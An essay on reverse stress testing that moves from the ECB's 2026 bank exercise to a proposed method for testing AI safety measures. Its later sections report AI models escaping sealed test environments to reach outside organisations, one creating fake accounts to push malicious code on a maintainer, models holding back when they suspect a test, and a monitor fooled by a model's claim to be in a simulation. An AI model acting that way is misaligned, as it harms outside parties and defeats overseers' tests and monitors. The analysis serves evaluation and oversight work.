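| Tighten lending standards | 47% | Nobody's, with the same effect on borrowers |
| Cut costs | 44% | Mostly the bank's own |
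| Sell portfolios or other assets | 40% | Buyers with money to spend |
| Change the rates on deposits and loans | 39% | Customers who accept the new rates |
| Issue shares or obtain other new capital | 22% | Investors willing to buy bank shares in a crisis |

The first two columns are the ECB's figures. The last column matters because an action many banks choose isn't necessarily a bad one. If 65 banks cut their dividends together, each still keeps the money, and the cut may alarm investors less than it would at one bank alone. But if 44 banks try to sell portfolios, they need buyers, and in a crisis other banks are usually selling too.

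A sale helps only if the price is high enough. Suppose the example bank, now at 9%, sells a tenth of its loans, worth 80, and its risk-weighted assets fall by a tenth to 450. If the buyer pays full value, the bank's capital ratio rises to 10%. If the buyer pays 10% less, the bank loses 8 and the ratio falls to 8.2%, lower than before the sale. In this example, the sale raises the ratio only if the discount is below about 5.6%. A plan that assumes a 3% discount looks sensible for one bank, but it could easily become harmful when dozens of others have the same plan.

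The supervisor found this assumption by comparing the banks' plans. A bank's staff might have suspected that others would be selling too, but they couldn't have confirmed it without seeing the other 109 plans. The Bank of England made the same kind of discovery in its system-wide exercise, when it compared firms' answers and found that funds expected to borrow more than banks said they would lend.

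The Basel Committee had already warned of this general danger in 2009, when it told banks to test their hedges and collateral under conditions in which "multiple institutions simultaneously could be pursuing similar risk mitigating strategies". The counts let banks act on that warning. A bank preparing its next plan can now see that two in five of its peers intend to sell assets, and its board can ask how well the plan would work if assets sold for 10% less.

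The ECB also found weaknesses that a bank could have discovered on its own. Some banks expected to raise capital or sell loans at ambitious prices in the bad markets of their own scenario. Others listed actions outside their approved plans, which nobody may have reviewed thoroughly. Under the FSA's old procedure, a bank accepted a scenario only if the business still failed after every management action, which gave it a reason to ask what could stop each action. In the ECB's exercise, banks reached the target first and then described how they would recover, so they had no reason to look for flaws in the recovery.

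### Did anyone see the Strait of Hormuz coming?

The last kind of assumption is that the model includes everything that matters. The outbreak of war in Iran in late February 2026, less than three months after the ECB's request, provided an unplanned check on this. The Strait of Hormuz closed, cutting off the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil and gas. Central Banking's *Crisis?* reports that ECB officials felt vindicated, but that some banks had focused mainly on tariffs.

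About a quarter of the 110 banks explicitly named a Middle East conflict, including a closure of the strait, as a trigger. According to the consultancy KPMG, most banks had settled on their scenarios well before the fighting began, which suggests that at least some of that quarter did not take the idea from the news in March. This is one firm's account, however, and some banks may have added the war after it started.

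The banks may have been remembering the previous summer's headlines. In June 2025 Israel and Iran had fought for twelve days, and Iran's parliament had backed closing the Strait of Hormuz, so including a closure in a scenario that winter didn't take unusual foresight. Banks also often named other familiar dangers, including an escalation of the war in Ukraine, trade disruption between China and the United States, and tensions over Taiwan. Tariffs had dominated the economic news of 2025. Haldane's point about easily recalled dangers seems to apply here, since the dangers the banks named look much like those that had recently been in the news.

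The other three-quarters should not be marked wrong, because the ECB had asked each bank for the scenario most relevant to it, which need not be the most likely one. The exact trigger also may not matter much. KPMG found that in many scenarios a sharp rise in energy prices pushed companies into insolvency and people out of work. A bank whose scenario had the conflict in Ukraine raising energy prices had therefore analysed much of what a closed strait would do to its borrowers, while a bank that had considered only tariffs probably had not.

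The war also exposed a factor that even the banks with the right trigger had mostly left out. It interrupted supplies of helium, urea and synthetic polymers, which a wide range of factories and farms need. KPMG says that few banks had enough data to trace such a shortage along supply chains to particular borrowers. A bank can write "closure of the Strait of Hormuz" at the top of its scenario and still not know that a customer will have to stop production for lack of helium. (KPMG advises banks on this kind of work, so it has an interest in finding that they need more of it, though the gap it describes is believable.)

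None of this shows whether the banks' loss estimates were right. In March, Zawya reported that bank shares had fallen since the start of the war but that market moves had been orderly, so there was no collapse at that stage to compare with the scenarios.

The operational disruptions that banks listed may also show what they overlooked. Cyberattacks appeared in 86 of the 110 submissions, and 57 banks ranked them as the main disruption. Failures at outside service providers appeared in 44. Only ten banks listed damage to physical assets, even though war was one of the most common triggers. Each bank could name at most five disruptions, so some may have considered physical damage but ranked it too low to include. The ECB did not count any of these disruptions towards the 300 points, so banks had less reason to estimate their cost.

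The exercise was also limited to geopolitical risk, so a bank more likely to fail because of fraud, a local property crash or years of scandal had no occasion to report that. A bank in Credit Suisse's position, weakened by scandal, could have submitted an excellent scenario about Taiwan without mentioning its main weakness.

### Where to look for what is missing

The Basel Committee said in 2009 that reverse stress tests are particularly useful for new products and markets that have never been through a crisis, and for positions that are hard to sell. It also suggested looking at businesses where the bank's ordinary models show an exceptionally good return for the risk.

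The last suggestion is to search for positions that a model reports as highly profitable and almost riskless. Such a position may be a bargain, but the model may also be leaving out the reason others pay so well for someone to take it. This search would have flagged UBS's hedged mortgage positions, which a search for large losses would have missed because the bank's models treated them as riskless. It also needs no data on past crises, unlike the statistical searches, which exclude scenarios that look implausible given past data.

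Under a similar rule from the Committee, supervisors should question a bank's method when the effect of a stress test seems unrealistically low. The ECB in effect applied this rule when it noticed the liquidity ratios that barely moved.

### Imagining that the plan has already failed

People still have to think of the missing factor, and psychologists have studied whether starting from the failure helps. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), in *Back to the Future*, asked people to explain events, and separately varied whether an event was in the past or the future and whether its outcome was certain. When people took the outcome as certain, they gave longer explanations with a higher share of concrete episodes rather than general tendencies. Placing the event in the past made little difference when the outcome was equally certain.

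That fits the logic of a reverse stress test well, since the useful step seems to be telling managers to treat the failure as a fact. A manager who has to explain why lenders left will need to describe something that happened.

The psychologist Gary Klein turned the idea into a procedure called the premortem. The leader of a team announces that its plan has failed badly, each member privately writes down reasons, and the team goes through the lists together. In a 2007 article for Harvard Business Review, Klein wrote that the 1989 research had found a 30% improvement in people's ability to identify reasons for future outcomes correctly. This popular figure overstates the 1989 research. The experiments examined how people explained events but did not score whether the explanations were correct, and a longer list of causes is useful only if some of the additions are real dangers.

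Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the procedure in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*. They gave 178 people a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic and divided them into groups that assessed it in different ways. The premortem lowered people's confidence in the plan more than the other methods did, which included criticising it and listing its pros and cons. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with, as they were at most banks in 2006. The experiment could not show whether its participants were too confident, because there was no real epidemic to test the plan against. The study was also not independent, since Klein had invented the technique.

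Unlike the participants in these experiments, a bank's staff have bonuses and careers that depend on the plan, so they may keep quiet about a weakness that would be expensive to fix. But they also know things that an outsider reading a short description can't. At some banks, retail lenders had already turned against subprime loans before the traders did. Private lists could have brought the lenders' existing worry to the board, if someone had invited the lenders to take part.

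### Does any of this prevent failures?

No published study appears to have measured whether banks that run reverse stress tests well fail less often. Even the quality of the tests is mostly secret. The ECB published its findings without naming banks, so outsiders can't track what happens to the ones with muted liquidity figures.

The comparison would be hard to make even with the names. Covi and Škrinjarić put the average chance that a British bank defaults at 0.7% a year. Suppose 55 of the 110 banks test well, the other 55 test badly, and good testing halves the chance of failure. The expected number of failures over ten years would be about two in the first group and four in the second. Luck could easily produce or hide that difference. Bank failures also tend to cluster, so ten years of data would be even less informative. The banks that test well are probably better managed in other respects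 too, so fewer failures among them might not be due to the testing.

Some easier questions are also open. Nobody seems to have given the same bank's staff a forward test and a reverse test and compared the assumptions each revealed. Nor has anyone published an experiment that planted a false link in a bank's model to see whether a reverse test would find it. The ECB's report records what banks said they would do in a crisis, but it came out too early to show whether any of them changed its funding, lending or plans as a result of the exercise. The ECB (2026) says that supervisors will follow up with banks whose liquidity figures or rescue plans looked unrealistic. It will not adjust its capital guidance because of the exercise, but poor work can count against a bank's governance and so affect its binding capital requirement. Banks therefore still have some incentive to look good, even though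 the test has no pass mark.

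## How would a reverse stress test of an AI safety measure be carried out?

AI developers also make safety claims that depend on conditions perhaps nobody has tested. A misuse filter protects the public only if it recognises the misuse, and a pre-release test is informative only if the model behaves in the test as it will after release. In a reverse stress test of such a safety measure, testers would assume that it had failed and look for what allowed the failure.

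### Who has proposed it

Very few people have proposed reverse stress tests of AI safety measures by name. The most direct proposal is *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity. They adapt bank supervision to AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, for example by moving money or changing records. They single out reverse stress testing because it suits a tester who can't list the dangerous scenarios in advance, which they consider the normal situation with agents.

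Part of their mathematics works backwards from a loss that an institution refuses to accept. If an agent does something irreversible that costs at least θ in a share p of its sessions, and p is below 1%, then the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions is at least θ × p / 0.01. In their illustration, θ is $50,000 and p is about 0.59%, so this average is at least about $30,000. To meet the limit of $2,500, p would have to fall to 0.05% or less, which is one session in 2,000.

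Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention can achieve this, and that no amount of reviewing or reversing the agent's actions would be enough. Their figures are invented, and the result depends partly on their assumption that reviewers can't intercept the irreversible action. But an institution that trusts its reviewers would have to dispute that assumption openly, which is much of the purpose of working backwards.

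*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts six mechanisms from the post-2008 bank rules into rules for the models that AI developers use internally. None of the six is a stress test, but the closest is the "living will", which for a bank is a plan for its own orderly closure and for a developer would be a plan for shutting down a dangerous model. Mehta expects that writing such plans would reveal hidden dependencies before a crisis.

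Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* proposes a registry of responses. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and developers, cloud companies and government agencies would each file what they would do in them. This is a forward exercise, since the authority supplies the event, but the answers could be compared, as the Bank of England did in its system-wide exercise. Judge's *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, written for Microsoft, describes the bank tests with the aim of improving AI testing.

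Stress testing the financial system against AI does not test whether an AI developer's safety measures work. The Bank of England will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of whether financial firms can withstand cyber incidents, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) contains a proposal to test the financial system against many firms' AI models failing in the same way.

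Engineers were working backwards from accidents long before reverse stress testing was introduced in finance. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Ritchie Lee, 2018) describes a computer search for the most likely path to a failure and applies it to a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions. The problem is much like finding a bank's most likely route to a given loss, but this search runs in a simulator and finds a sequence of events. One version looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another, which would suit a developer comparing a new model with the last one.

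Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), an established method in safety engineering, starts with the losses to be avoided and works back to the controls that could fail to prevent them. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) considers how developers could fit STPA into their own safety procedures. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA and two related methods to a coding agent working inside an AI company, to look for risks that tests of the model alone may miss.

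So AI developers can learn more from how bank supervision organizes reverse stress tests than from the idea of starting with a failure and asking what could cause it, which they already know. Above all, every firm has to answer that question, and someone outside the firms reads all the answers together.

### Translating the steps

Nobody appears to have published a procedure for reverse stress testing a developer's safety measure, but one can be built from the Financial Services Authority's method for banks.

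The developer first names a harm and the threshold at which it counts as failure. The description should be specific enough that two people looking at the same records would probably agree on whether the harm had happened. "A model under test gains access to a computer belonging to someone outside the test" is specific enough, but "the model behaves badly" is too vague. Developers' published policies don't always meet this standard. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares the large developers, found that their safety frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to decide.

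The team then assumes that the harm has occurred despite every emergency step the company had planned. If switching off the model would have prevented the harm, the team has to explain why nobody switched it off in time. This step is probably as revealing for a developer as for a bank, since a developer's emergency plans have rarely been used.

Next, the team works back to the conditions that would have allowed the harm and ranks them. It will rarely have the data to estimate probabilities, but the FSA let banks do without them. The team can rank accidents by how likely they seem. For deliberate attacks, Nagaraj and Lee suggest asking what resources each would require of the attacker. In their simulations, a moderate push on several weaknesses at once, rather than an extreme push on one, determines how much protection is needed.

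The opposite of each failure condition is an assumption on which the safety measure depends. Beside each assumption, the developer records the evidence for it, who gathered that evidence and when, and what result would show the assumption to be false. Sometimes the developer will have to record that nobody has checked the assumption.

Finally, an outsider compares the answers of several developers, as a bank supervisor would, and asks about anything that only one of them left out. The outsider can also count the dependencies they have in common. Mehta lists several that AI developers may share, including cloud providers, sets of tests and software tools. Mehta also wants a central body to issue an alert when the same type of attack works at two or more developers.

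It isn't obvious who would run a reverse stress test. Government institutes that test models are one candidate. Another might be an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American brokers. In July 2026 Lawfare described a proposal to create one, which the US Treasury secretary had reportedly helped to develop.

### A sealed test environment

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it can break into computers. They often remove its misuse filters so they can measure everything it can do. They then rely on isolation, running the test in a closed environment with only imitation targets so that nothing the model does can reach anyone outside.

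Suppose a developer ran a reverse stress test on this safety measure, starting from a failure in which a model under test gains unauthorised access to an outsider's computer and does damage before anyone stops it. For this to happen, the environment must have a way out, the model must use it harmfully, and the people responsible must fail to step in. Each can happen in more than one way, and working through them gives a list like this.

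| Assumption | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The environment has no connection to the outside | A check of every route out before each test |
| The isolation software has no flaw that the model can exploit | Closely supervised attempts to break out, inside a second sealed environment |
| The model can complete its task without leaving | A known solution that works inside the environment |
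| A model that reached a real system would recognise it and stop | Tests with realistic surroundings and conflicting clues |
| Somebody would notice in time and end the test | A live alarm, and drills that time the response |
| Contractors who run tests meet the same conditions | Written responsibilities, and inspection of the contractor's own set-up |
| One mistake can't defeat several protections at once | A search for shared causes, such as one team configuring two barriers |

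The last assumption is easy to leave out, but a hypothetical example shows how much can depend on it. A developer runs 100,000 of these tests a year and will accept a 1% chance that any of them leads to an escape. If the runs are independent, the probability of escape in each one can be at most one in ten million. The developer can't demonstrate a rate that low by counting clean runs, because it would need 30 million of them. After n runs without a failure, the usual statistical rule excludes, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 3/n.

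The target looks achievable with two barriers if they fail independently. Each can then fail once in about 3,200 runs, because 1/3,200 × 1/3,200 is roughly one in ten million, and about 9,500 trials of each barrier without a failure would be enough. But if one configuration mistake disables both barriers in one run out of every 10,000, the developer should expect ten escapes a year, and testing each barrier by itself would not have revealed the problem.

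Correlation had the same effect on the mortgage lender's odds of failure. Nagaraj and Lee find a milder version of this effect in their simulated agents, where a single attack makes harmful actions more likely, harder to detect and more far-reaching. The average financial loss is 2.1 times what they get by multiplying the separate averages.

### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of about 141,000 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic found a fourth incident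 in August.

In all four, the model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the environment connected. Neither Anthropic nor the outside company that had built the environments knew about the connection, because of a misunderstanding between them.

Most of the list's assumptions failed in at least one of these incidents. The environment was not sealed. Some models couldn't reach their intended target from inside it and looked elsewhere. One model recognised that its target was a real company and carried on. Another stopped once it concluded that the system was real, but when Anthropic replayed parts of that run for its September assessment, the model continued the attack more often than not. Nobody noticed the incidents at the time. The earliest dated from January, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic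 had reached by the end of July had not detected anything. The assumption about flaws in the isolation software failed at OpenAI, whereas Anthropic's models left through an open path.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) admits to "largely relying on a single layer of defense". The company now makes requests that cover most of the list. It asks everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify the isolation before every evaluation, confirm that the task can be solved, state what the model may and may not touch, and monitor each run live.

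This agreement is weak evidence for the method because, as with the Northern Rock example, anyone who draws up such a list after the summer of 2026 already knows what went wrong. A team in 2025 might have written far more about a brilliant model defeating the isolation than about a contractor's settings.

The main assumption wasn't really hidden either. Everybody who uses a sealed environment knows that it has to be sealed, and Anthropic wrote in July that testing without safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", but the assumption lacked a check. If a reverse stress test would have helped, it would probably have done so more through the routine question of who had last verified the connection and when than through imagination.

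The list also omits the false statement to the models that they were in a simulation, which may look harmless or even like a precaution. It mattered because, according to Anthropic's September assessment, the models tended to explain away evidence that contradicted it. In July the company had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misaligned behaviour, but by September it had decided that biased reasoning and recklessness were also to blame. Anthropic now wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone has left the connection open, which would make the old wording false.

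The same false belief could also make a second protection fail. Anthropic later tested several monitors on the records, and one would probably have missed the most serious incident because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. The last assumption in the table, that the barriers are independent, would therefore have been false for a developer relying on the model's judgement and this monitor.

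Comparison between developers has better support because the evidence for it doesn't come from hindsight. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure and found the first three incidents a day later, although they dated back as far as April. One developer's accident led another to question an assumption it could have checked at any time. An outsider collecting lists of assumptions might have prompted the same question without an accident, though nobody has tried this.

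Some of the assumptions are still hard to support. Anthropic recreated one situation in a simulation and tested its models in it. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models took such actions only when they correctly said that their surroundings were simulated. The lower figures are encouraging, but a simulated test can't establish what a model would do if it recognised that a system was real, so the evidence for assumptions about that behaviour is still thin. Anthropic has also given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to the records for its own investigation.

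### What it would add to existing practice

Developers already examine their safety measures in several ways, and the backward question adds more to some of these than to others.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published policies on testing their models for severe risks and limiting those risks. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes the usual design, in which a developer announces the tests it will run, a capability threshold (the level of dangerous ability that matters), and the safeguards it will add if a model reaches that threshold. Such a policy is triggered when a test detects the ability. A reverse stress test would assume that the model had the ability and the test missed it. The testers might not have tried hard enough, the model might have acquired the ability later when someone connected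 it to new tools, or it might have recognised the test and held back. Nagaraj and Lee find no equivalent in banking for this last problem. Mengesha complains that developers' policies "implicitly assume that preventative measures will succeed", and this exercise would make a developer plan for those measures to fail.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes safety cases, which each assess one particular system, from safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies. The argument runs from evidence to the conclusion that the system is safe, but a well-made one already includes some backward reasoning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which recommends methods from established safety engineering, gives an example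 built around two hazardous events: dangerous weapons-related capabilities and a model that deceives its developer.

Google DeepMind comes closest to the bank method with what it calls alignment stress tests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how testers pick a property that a safety argument relies on and try to find a situation in which that property fails. This is a good way to test an assumption the argument states, but a search that starts from the harm is more likely to find something the argument leaves out, such as a contractor's settings. Neither method can prove that a system is safe, and the Google DeepMind paper warns that its tests are better at establishing weaknesses than guarantees.

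In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a speaker explains that Anthropic uses the weaker term "risk report" for its own documents because other industries expect a safety case to rest on rigorous methods and decades of failure statistics, which AI safety doesn't have. The first report took about 60 pages to argue that the risk of catastrophe from sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was very low, and a separate team inside Anthropic checked it. A reverse stress test would add a chapter that assumes the sabotage has happened and ranks the possible explanations. The missing statistics would matter less for a ranking, and readers could also use it to see which piece of bad news should worry them most.

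Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model or its safeguards, provides some of the best evidence that an assumption holds. Its value depends on who does it and with what access. Nagaraj and Lee want red teams to have the competence to find flaws, an incentive to look for them and enough influence to block a release. Mehta would discount the hours of testers who have less access, so that 1,000 hours using only the public interface would count as 200, before a further adjustment for independence. But a red team attacks only what it has been asked to attack, and one attacking Claude would not have discovered that two companies had misunderstood each other about an internet connection. Working backwards from a failure first could show where a red team is needed and where someone should check the setup directly.

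The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them adversarially and report serious incidents. Mehta notes that a code of practice, completed in July 2025, turns these duties into working procedures. The code also calls for developers to write scenarios for the serious risks they identify. Such a scenario can trace how the model might cause harm but end halfway because the developer's safeguards prevent the harm. The EU's AI Office, which oversees these models, could ask for at least one scenario per risk in which the main safeguard and the emergency plan have already failed. It would then have several developers' answers to the same question.

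## Where does the comparison between banks and AI developers fail?

When a bank reports how it could fail, its supervisor can measure the damage in percentage points of the bank's capital ratio, look up how often other banks have lost that much, and make the bank hold more capital. The bank's loans stay the same while the supervisor does this. A regulator of AI developers would have almost none of these advantages. The lack of anything like capital matters a great deal, though some of the other gaps matter less than they appear to.

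### Harms with no common unit

In its 2026 exercise the ECB set 110 very different banks the same target, a fall of 300 basis points in the capital ratio. Nobody could set AI developers a comparable target, because there is no agreed way to add up the harms involved. A model might help someone make a pathogen, break into a hospital's computers or sabotage its own developer's research. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that developers' claims on the subject are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove.

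AI developers also lack a long record of failures from which to estimate odds, and the first counts from 2026 would be easy to misuse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a UK AISI hacking test, or about one in five. Anthropic's July search of its own records had found about one incident in 47,000 runs. UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so the two rates describe different conditions, and a developer could not use either to predict the rate under other conditions.

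However, reverse stress tests never depended on such numbers, because the FSA accepted rankings and written accounts instead. A common unit can also be misleading, as Credit Suisse's healthy capital ratio was before the bank collapsed.

This answers only part of the objection. Suppose a team ranks a contractor's mistake as a likelier cause of escape than a flaw in the isolation software. The true yearly odds might be 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, or they might be 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. In both cases the team should address the risk of a contractor's mistake first. But whether it should run the tests at all depends on which pair of odds is right, and the team can't work that out from the ranking. So a qualitative test can help a team decide what to fix first, but not whether a model is safe enough to release.

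### Models that recognise a test

Bankers adjust their models and portfolios when a stress test is coming, but the test doesn't change how the mortgages perform. An AI model receives the test as input, so it may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may do things it would not do to real people, so a test can overstate the danger. A model that suspects someone is checking its conduct may hold back, so a test can also understate the danger. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 80% of runs, testers will see misbehaviour in 2% of all runs. If its successor suspects a test in 95% of runs, they will see misbehaviour in 0.5%. The successor looks four times as safe, although its conduct in real situations is the same.

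The best current evidence comes from the same UK AISI test, in July 2026. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the run from just before the attack, with a simulator in place of the internet. They edited the model's summary of its work so far to include as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

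Even with all 16 additions, Mythos 5 still attacked in every observed run. When asked about the same situation separately, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. With a further section that told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A developer therefore can't rely on one of the assumptions behind the sealed test environment, that a model will stop once it has good evidence that its target is real. The problem isn't limited to Mythos 5, since six of the seven models in the replays often attacked after giving the right answer when asked.

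It is much harder to tell whether newer models are safer. In a further set of 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5, another newer Anthropic model, never did. But Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test in only 2% of runs, and the newer models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models behaved better or were better at detecting tests. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

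The result for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is doubtful for the opposite reason. The model tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it wrote that its tools' results were fabricated, so it might behave differently towards a real target. Because all of these figures come from hacking exercises, and much of the analysis relies on reasoning that the models wrote themselves, the figures don't measure the rate of misconduct in ordinary use.

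Testers can try to make their tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built test runs that the models they examined could not reliably distinguish from records of real use. This may not last. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that, in the same month, an agent inside one of the institute's closed environments identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures, and inferred who was operating it. In UK AISI's sabotage tests that spring, Claude Mythos Preview continued an act of sabotage 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. The institute urged caution about these tests, partly because models increasingly notice that they are being tested.

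A reverse stress test is less exposed to this problem than an ordinary one, because much of it concerns contractors, network settings and alarms, which a model can't improve by behaving well. It also looks for failures, and bad conduct is informative even from a model that thought its surroundings were fake. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such conduct as important evidence. Good conduct from a model that suspected a test deserves much less weight. It is safest not to rely on it, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

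### Yearly tests and monthly models

Mortgages last for decades, so a test of a bank's balance sheet on 31 December still describes most of the bank the following summer. AI developers replace their models within months. By the time UK AISI published its findings on Mythos 5 in October, Anthropic had released successors. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July but appeared on 5 November. METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from those models had been low, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

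UK AISI has found that the length of hacking tasks models can complete alone doubles every few months. If it doubles every four months, the models in each yearly test will be able to complete tasks eight times as long as the models in the previous test could.

But the method doesn't require a fixed date. A developer can recheck each assumption when something changes that could make it false. After a new model arrives, the developer needs to recheck any assumption that depends on what models can't do, such as finding a flaw in the isolation software. The assumption about who is responsible for the contractor's network settings needs rechecking when the contractor or the staff change instead. Repeating the exercise this way takes much less work than starting again.

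A new model can't be the only trigger, because UK AISI also found that giving agents more computing power changes how capable they appear and how hard a task they can solve. A developer could make an existing model more dangerous by letting it work for longer. Bank supervisors have been slow to react to such changes too, including Silicon Valley Bank's rapid growth.

### Nothing to absorb the loss

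The hardest difference to address seems to be the harm that follows when a danger is overlooked. A bank that overlooks one may still survive on its capital, but when an AI developer does, the harm falls on other people. The developer may be able to compensate them, but money can't undo the release of a pathogen or make stolen data secret again. A reverse stress test of an AI safety measure therefore has to be more complete than a bank's, even though there is less evidence to base it on.

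One possible substitute is a delay before release. A regulator could match the delay to the result, as with a capital requirement, so that a developer with more unchecked assumptions would wait longer. Because waiting would cost money, the developer would have a reason to do the checks, but also a reason to leave assumptions off the list. There is some precedent, since Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. But a delay protects only against harms after release. Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's project during a test, and developers also use powerful models inside their own companies.

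Restricting access is more like holding fewer risky assets than holding more capital. If only vetted customers can use a model, fewer people can misuse it. This protection ends when others catch up. In mid-2026 UK AISI reported that two recent open models, which anyone can download, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A developer that restricts a strong hacking model may therefore give everyone else around half a year to repair their software, and less if the gap keeps shrinking. If the developer releases the model for download, it can't restrict access later. UK AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data worked for open protein models, but someone might be able to reverse the effect with further training.

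A fast, prepared shutdown can limit harm that has already begun. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions an hour, and staff need three hours to notice a problem, two to agree on what to do and one to switch the agent off. The agent will take 1,200 actions before it stops. Halving the switch-off time would prevent 100 of those actions, whereas an alarm that alerted staff within ten minutes would prevent nearly 570. Managers may also hesitate if customers depend on the model, so the company should decide in advance who can order a shutdown without asking anyone else.

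A developer could delay a release, restrict a model or switch it off, and a reverse stress test could help by requiring the developer to explain how each measure might fall short. But somebody has to suspect a danger before taking any of these measures, whereas a bank's capital absorbs even losses that nobody foresaw.

### The right to look and the power to act

The ECB did not need the 110 banks' permission to see their confidential figures. Outside reviewers of AI developers mostly work by invitation.

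METR has had unusually generous access to Anthropic. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give a METR team access like that of Anthropic's own employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff had by the end of that month spent eleven weeks at the company, studying how much AI was speeding up its research. They held about fifteen interviews, examined internal data and took no payment.

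The access made a difference. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document and allowed that the factor might be above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Readers of the public version could not tell how close to 2 the factor might be.

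Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's account. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. It also says METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

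The ECB published its findings without naming banks, so secrecy alone doesn't separate METR from a bank supervisor. But a bank can't cancel an ECB check halfway through, and the ECB can impose consequences on a bank for a weakness. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. A subpoena would at least put that evidence before people with the power to act.

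Governments have begun to claim powers over AI developers. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government would see leading models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. An October analysis in Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell what the government checks or how well it does so.

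The EU's AI Office is closer to a bank supervisor. Under the AI Act, the European Commission, which contains the Office, can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and restrict their sale. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the power to fine these developers starts in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how the Commission will use it. The accompanying code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but leaves unclear what that means.

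The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November 2026, is much weaker. The Next Web reports that the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, while Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

| Arrangement | What the reviewer can see | What can happen to the firm |
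|---|---|---|
| Bank supervision | Confidential data, by right | A higher capital requirement |
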